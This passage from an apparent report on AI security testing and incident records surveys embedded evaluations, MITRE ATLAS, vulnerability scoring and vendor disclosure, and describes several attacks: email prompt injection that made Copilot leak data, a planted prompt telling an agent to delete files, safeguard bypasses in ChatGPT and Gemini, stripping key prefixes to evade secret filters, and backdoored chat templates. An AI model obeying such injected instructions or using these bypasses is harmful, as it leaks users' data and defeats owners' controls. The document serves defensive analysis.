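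| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, without payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

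Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's staff may talk to approved OpenAI employees. They can publish what they learn in these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public about the refusal. The paper describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

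Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

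These arrangements go some way towards the transparency centres that Microsoft's researchers wanted in 2020, but the evaluators mostly look for models that misbehave on their own or escape monitoring. A buyer worried about poisoned data or a stolen model would learn little from most of their evaluations.

### Microsoft's alliance and the OWASP manual

Microsoft has chosen a looser relationship with outsiders. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published on 27 July 2026, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who also led the 2020 survey, introduces the company's External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents and is recruiting specialists to join its red teaming where its own staff lack expertise, for example in a particular language.

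The laboratories can spend the money as they like, which protects their independence. The sums are small. Pistorius (2026) reports a gift of $25,000 to a group at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for one of its groups. If all 18 gifts were that size, the total would be $450,000. The programme may well produce new tests, but the gifts do not require the laboratories to examine a Microsoft product or publish an assessment of it.

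The security foundation OWASP has concentrated on method. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, dated 20 October 2026, divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places an attacker could reach, exploitation, persistence, assessing the impact, reporting and repair. The manual covers agents as well as models and stresses findings that others can reproduce. It was open for public comment by 1 July, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* gives criteria for choosing a red teaming company or tool.

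Most scanners focus on exploitation and reporting, so testers could use the manual to check for work that a scan leaves out. If two teams follow it, a buyer can compare their reports more easily. But a manual can't give an auditor access to a company's logs or make the company fix anything.

### Legal demand for testing

The EU AI Act gives some companies a reason to test their systems even if published attacks haven't worried them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no maximum attack success rate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until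 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

Different rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to protect them against cyberattacks and evaluate them, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give its risk framework to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules, though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

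The Act can't explain the first scanners, because Garak appeared in June 2023, more than a year before the Act came into force. Legal demand has more clearly affected products that help with paperwork. Ojewale and colleagues, for example, found paid services that track new regulations for clients.

Published attacks may also have influenced the law. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, mentioned data poisoning and inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. The draft appeared six months after the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, but academics had used both ideas for years, so their research is a more likely source. Under the Act, most makers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, so the law will probably help sellers of software that produces test records more than it helps outside auditors.

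## 2021 to 2026: recording, scoring and repairing weaknesses

Companies often keep the audit reports and test results they commission private, so other developers cannot learn from a weakness unless somebody publishes it. Somebody must also repair the weakness to make users safer. In 2020 Microsoft's researchers found that machine learning lacked shared records of attacks, an agreed way to score flaws, and guidance on repairs. Of the three, shared records have improved most since then.

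### How ATLAS grew

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix became MITRE ATLAS in 2021. Eidson reports in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* that McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined for the new version, and that MITRE hoped a stronger name would encourage wider use.

| Date | Case studies |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | 13 |
| October 2021 | 15 |
| October 2023 | 22 |
| April 2025 | 32 |
| November 2025 | 42 |
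| 6 February 2026 | 52 |
| March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 68 |

The first two figures come from release notes, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) and MITRE's *October 2021* (2021). The others are counts of entries by creation date in the data file that MITRE (2026) published at the end of July. Some of these dates are wrong. The entry for the December 2022 attack on PyTorch users, for example, has a creation date ten months before the attack. But counting by these dates gives a total of 33 for September 2025, which matches the figure in MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

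The catalogue of case studies grew very unevenly. MITRE added no case studies between the end of October 2023 and the middle of March 2025, although it updated other parts of ATLAS. During that gap, Microsoft released PyRIT and the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect. About two-thirds of the catalogue (46 entries) dates from the 17 months after the gap.

ATLAS entries also tend to appear long after the attacks they describe. Invariant Labs published its attack through tool descriptions on 1 April 2025 and released a scanner ten days later, but the ATLAS entry dates from 31 March 2026. The 2022 attempts to evade a phishing-page detector took almost three years to appear, though the four OpenClaw cases took less than two weeks. A toolmaker who reads security researchers' blogs will usually learn of an attack well before it reaches ATLAS.

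### Who carried out the attacks

MITRE labels 18 of the 68 case studies as incidents and 50 as exercises, meaning attacks by researchers or red teams. The share of incidents has hardly changed, from 4 of the first 13 entries to 12 of the 46 added since March 2025. In one of the 18 incidents, the Clearview AI case, the intruder was also a security researcher.

| Who carried out the exercises | Number |
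|---|---|
| Security companies, sometimes with partners | 27 |
| Independent researchers and bloggers | 10 |
| University and corporate research groups | 7 |
| Security teams at Microsoft and MITRE | 5 |
| A news site's research team | 1 |

The data file omits the names of the people who submitted the entries, so it can't be used to count them. It lists who reported 17 of the 18 incidents. Eight were security companies, and six were organisations whose own product or service was affected. The other three were Ant Group, Microsoft's incident response team and Ukraine's national cyber response team.

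Trend Micro's account of its own entry shows why a company might contribute. Its researchers found more than 8,000 container registries (stores of packaged software) exposed to the internet, about 70 per cent of which let strangers change the contents. The registries held over 1,000 AI models that an attacker could have copied or altered. Trend Micro calls the entry a "major milestone", stresses that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, and promotes its own security platform in the same article. It also calls the case a "real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE classes it as an exercise, and its summary describes only what an attacker could have done.

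Researchers who break into famous products gain publicity, but companies that suffer attacks risk embarrassment and lawsuits. Researchers also prefer targets their readers know, so ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot products appear repeatedly in ATLAS. A bank's private fraud model is much less likely to appear, however often criminals attack it. According to Trend Micro, MITRE's Secure AI project encourages companies to share anonymised incidents, which may reduce this bias. For now, ATLAS is good evidence that an attack is possible, but not of how common it is.

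About half of the 18 incidents involved fooling, corrupting or copying a model. In most of the others, attackers stole login details, planted malicious software or found computers that required no login. Some of the most profitable attacks were simple. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. He got past an identity check by wearing the same wig in his selfie as in the photo on a fake driving licence.

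About half of the 50 exercises used prompt injection, but it was rare among the incidents. In two incidents, an attacker planted a prompt for someone else's model or agent, and both attempts failed. In one, malware contained a message telling AI-based detectors to report it as harmless, but this did not work on the models Check Point tested. In the other, a prompt planted in an Amazon programming tool never ran because of a coding error. Criminals may have had successes that nobody noticed or reported, but the catalogue contains little evidence that such attacks are already widespread.

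Other collections fill some of the gaps. In 2022, Tidjon and Khomh studied attacks on machine learning using 15 cases from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the research literature. They used the cases from outside ATLAS to identify threats that it did not yet cover.

### From a record to a runnable test

ATLAS is available in formats that software can read. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021) explains that the whole catalogue is available as one structured text file, and that the website automatically checks the format of uploaded case studies. MITRE also publishes the data in STIX, a format that security products use to exchange information about threats. CIRCL's *mitre atlas attack pattern* provides the techniques for MISP, a platform where organisations share such information. A program can therefore find every case that used a particular technique, or compare a company's defences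 with the listed techniques.

Running an attack again is much harder, because the steps in a case study are written in prose for people to read. A tester would have to supply a lot even when working from the Proofpoint entry, which is one of the more detailed. It gives the name of the score that the researchers copied, its range of about 1 to 999, and examples of words that raised or lowered it.

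| Step in the Proofpoint entry | What a tester must add |
|---|---|
| Notice that email headers contain the model's scores | A filter that still reveals its scores |
| Send many emails and collect the scores | Sample emails and code to read the headers |
| Train a copy of the model | Training code and settings |
| Find words that improve the score | A search method |
| Send emails that use those words | A harmless test message and a definition of success |

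The entry links to the researchers' own code, which would help with some of this. 63 of the 68 entries link to at least one source, but most of the links lead to articles or papers, not code.

MITRE's Caldera is a free program for imitating attackers on a company's network. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* names the Arsenal plugin among the companion tools for ATLAS. Arsenal adds attacks on machine learning to Caldera and uses Microsoft's Counterfit to carry some of them out, so, like Counterfit, it probably works poorly on language models.

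Newer material comes from Secure AI, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with members such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes Secure AI's first attack playbooks, which carry out prompt injection against a company's chatbot. The playbooks are scripts for Ansible, a program that sets up and runs software automatically. The tester can choose which language model to attack. In May 2026 the code had not yet been publicly released, and its connection to Caldera was only planned. By then garak had offered runnable prompt injection tests for almost three years.

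Secure AI contributed more to the catalogue itself. By May it had added more than 20 case studies, 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and 10 countermeasures. ATLAS moved to monthly releases, and the project helped produce its first rapid response report, probably the OpenClaw investigation. The project also built a searchable map of the connections between entries, which a planned AI assistant will use to answer questions. MITRE now has a public code repository for the assistant.

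A new filter sorts techniques by the strength of the evidence for them. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The 2020 matrix had no way to rank risks, and the filter is a useful first step toward one. But a technique attackers have used once gets the same label as one they use every day, and the label doesn't reflect how much damage the technique can do.

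MITRE has also begun to cover AI in ATT&CK, its older and better-known catalogue. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version released on 13 October added techniques that target or use AI, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Security teams that already check their defences against ATT&CK will now find some of these techniques without consulting ATLAS.

### Why identifiers and severity scores fit models badly

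A CVE identifier works best when a flaw is in some versions of a product and absent from later ones. The attack on Amazon's programming tool fit this pattern. In July 2025 someone used an access token with excessive permissions to add a prompt to the tool's code, instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Version 1.84.0 contained the prompt and 1.85.0 did not, so a scanner can find affected computers by checking the version number.

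A language model often has no such boundary, because providers keep updating it and companies adapt their own copies. Its replies also vary, so one failed attempt to reproduce a flaw can't confirm that the flaw is gone.

Severity is also hard to score, because the harm depends on how a company uses the model. The same hidden instruction might work on a model in a chatbot with no tools, an assistant that can read private email, and an agent that can make payments, and one score can't describe the severity of all three cases. The usual 0-to-10 scoring system lets users adjust a score for their own installation, but published scores generally don't include that adjustment, so users have to make it themselves.

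OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that starts with the conventional score and adjusts it for features of an agent, such as its autonomy, memory and access to tools. This deals with part of the problem, since the payment agent would score higher than the chatbot. But someone must assess each agent separately, and two assessors may disagree about how autonomous it is. A severity score also doesn't measure how often an attack works, so it can't replace an attack success rate.

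CVE identifiers for AI products mostly apply to flaws in the software around the model. Only 6 of the 68 case summaries in ATLAS include one. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the case closest to a flaw in a model. An attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot read it while looking for information to answer the user. Copilot then put private data into a web request to the attacker's server, although the user hadn't opened the email or clicked a link. Microsoft gave the flaw an identifier, fixed it and found no evidence of criminal use. But the attack also had to get past restrictions on links and web content, so the identifier applies to a failure of the whole product.

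Another MITRE case shows that giving a flaw an identifier may not help, even with fairly ordinary software. Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many computers, runs programs sent to it without requiring a login. For at least seven months, attackers exploited Ray installations that were exposed to the internet. Ray's maintainer, Anyscale, fixed four of five reported flaws but disputed the fifth, the missing login, because it expects users to run Ray on a protected network. According to the researchers who found the attacks, static scans do not show the flaw while its identifier is disputed. Anyscale's design may be reasonable for careful users, but a company that relied on such a scan could have missed an attack already under way.

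### Other databases and reports to vendors

Several public databases record different information about the same event. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records weaknesses and test results, and ATLAS describes an attacker's steps. The ATLAS entry for the chatbot Tay links to both of the others. To understand an event fully, a researcher may need all three, because reports of harm often leave out the method and test results don't show that anyone was harmed.

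They also classify events differently. ATLAS lists the discovery that chatbots recommend nonexistent software packages as an exercise. The entry links to an item in the AI Incident Database about developers downloading such packages thousands of times. Adding up the databases' totals would therefore count some events twice and mix demonstrations with actual harm.

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the vendor first, often through a company that manages rewards for such reports. The vendor can fix the flaw quickly if it is in code the vendor controls. On 29 April 2026, Microsoft researchers told Anthropic that its programming agent, Claude Code, could leak passwords and keys when run automatically on GitHub. Anthropic fixed the problem six days later.

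Reports are less effective when several companies share responsibility. Researchers at Lumia Security found that an attacker could take login tokens from the memory of desktop programs for Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, then read or alter the victim's conversations. Anthropic closed the report because the attack was local, which it did not treat as a flaw. Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross a security boundary, and OpenAI said that any fix was up to Microsoft. The vendors had a fair argument, since someone who can read a program's memory already has considerable control of the computer, but the weakness was left unrepaired.

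Two vendors can also respond differently to the same report. In 2025 Pillar Security showed that invisible characters in a settings file could make programming assistants add malicious code to a project. Cursor considered this the user's responsibility, while GitHub added a warning for files that contain hidden text. The warning gave users a chance to notice the attack but did not change how the model behaved. Most AI vendors in an earlier study had no disclosure policy specific to AI, which may partly explain such inconsistent responses.

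### Logs and investigations

Good tools already exist for investigating some attacks on AI systems. In 2024 the security company Sysdig used CloudTrail, Amazon's log of cloud activity, to study criminals who had stolen login details for paid language models. They were setting up a service to give others access through the victims' accounts. Sysdig estimated that this could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day for one model. A sudden rise in use, or a login from an unfamiliar place, can reveal this kind of theft even if nobody saves the prompts.

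Prompt injection leaves less obvious traces because the login is genuine and the request comes from a real user. An investigator needs to see the document the model read, the model's reply and the actions it took. CyberDefenders believes that most security teams don't record model queries in a way that would reveal theft, and don't check prompts or tool calls. It offers no survey, but the claim is consistent with how few teams knew about these attacks in 2020.

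Saving every query is not enough to catch an attacker who spreads them across many accounts. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to send Claude 16 million queries and trained their own models on the answers. A busy programmer might easily exceed the average of about 670 queries per account, so a limit on each account's use would mostly inconvenience legitimate customers. To detect such a campaign, a company has to find links between accounts, such as similar prompts or shared payment details.

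Logs can leak information. In the Claude Code case, Microsoft identified GitHub's activity logs as one place where a stolen key might appear. A company that stores full prompts may also be storing customers' personal details and passwords. It has to restrict who can read the logs and decide how long to keep them. If it deletes them too soon, it may lose evidence of an attacker who has stayed hidden for a long time. Microsoft's investigators found that one attacker had spent several months inside a victim's network before they discovered SesameOp, a program that received the attacker's commands through an OpenAI service.

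Once investigators understand an attack, the usual first response is to cancel stolen keys and disconnect affected computers. This works less well if the attacker needs no account. Check Point demonstrated malware that communicated with its operator by having public AI assistants open web pages. The victim's company would see ordinary traffic to a trusted website and would have no key to cancel. It could block the assistants, but this would inconvenience staff who use them.

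### Repairs that leave the weakness in place

The most reliable repairs are changes to ordinary code. In May 2026 Microsoft reported a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its software for building agents. An agent passed text from a user to a search function, which ran part of the text as a program, so an attacker could take over the computer with a prompt. Developers can fix this by making the function treat the text only as data. An attacker may still fool the model, but can't use it to run a program by that route.

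Blocking the prompts in a report is a much weaker fix. Researchers at Zenity built a customer service agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and got it to email them private customer records. Microsoft quickly fixed the issue, and the researchers' prompts stopped working, but MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

Rules about an agent's actions can also be too narrow. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building new web addresses, because an attacker could make it put private data into one. Researchers at Radware got around this rule by giving ChatGPT a list of ready-made addresses, one for each character. ChatGPT could then send the word "cat" by opening the addresses for C, A and T in order, and the attacker's server could read the word from the sequence of requests. A safeguard in Google's Gemini stopped it from using sensitive tools in the same conversation turn in which it read untrusted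 text, but a researcher got around this by telling Gemini to wait until the next turn.

Filters that look for secrets have the same difficulty. Anthropic's keys begin with a recognisable set of characters. In the Claude Code attack, the researchers prompted the model to remove these characters before printing the key. Neither Claude's safeguards nor GitHub's search for leaked secrets then recognised the key, and the researchers could easily put the missing characters back. Attackers can also try to fool a filter that is itself a language model, as they did with the malware that Check Point found.

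Retraining can fix weaknesses that no filter recognises, but it changes the whole model. A developer may teach the model to refuse one attack and find that it now refuses harmless requests or has become vulnerable to something else, so the developer has to repeat earlier tests as well as run the new one. Retraining also fails if the poisoned examples are still in the data.

Downloading a training set again to repair a model can introduce malicious examples that the first download did not contain. Many large training sets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. If a website's name expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures or text. Researchers found that enough names were for sale to poison ten popular datasets. Keeping a fingerprint of every original item would reveal such changes, along with harmless ones.

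Sometimes the fault is in a part of the model file that retraining does not change. Some files include a template, a short piece of text and code that arranges the user's messages before the model reads them. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu hid malicious instructions in such templates. The instructions stayed inactive until a chosen trigger appeared. The attack worked on 18 models without any change to their weights, so a company that retrained the weights but reused the template would still have the backdoor.

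Replacing a suspect model with a fresh copy can also be risky. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that when a developer deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a malicious model to the old address. They used this to run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A company that restores a model by name alone could install the attacker's version, so it needs to record in advance the exact version it trusts.
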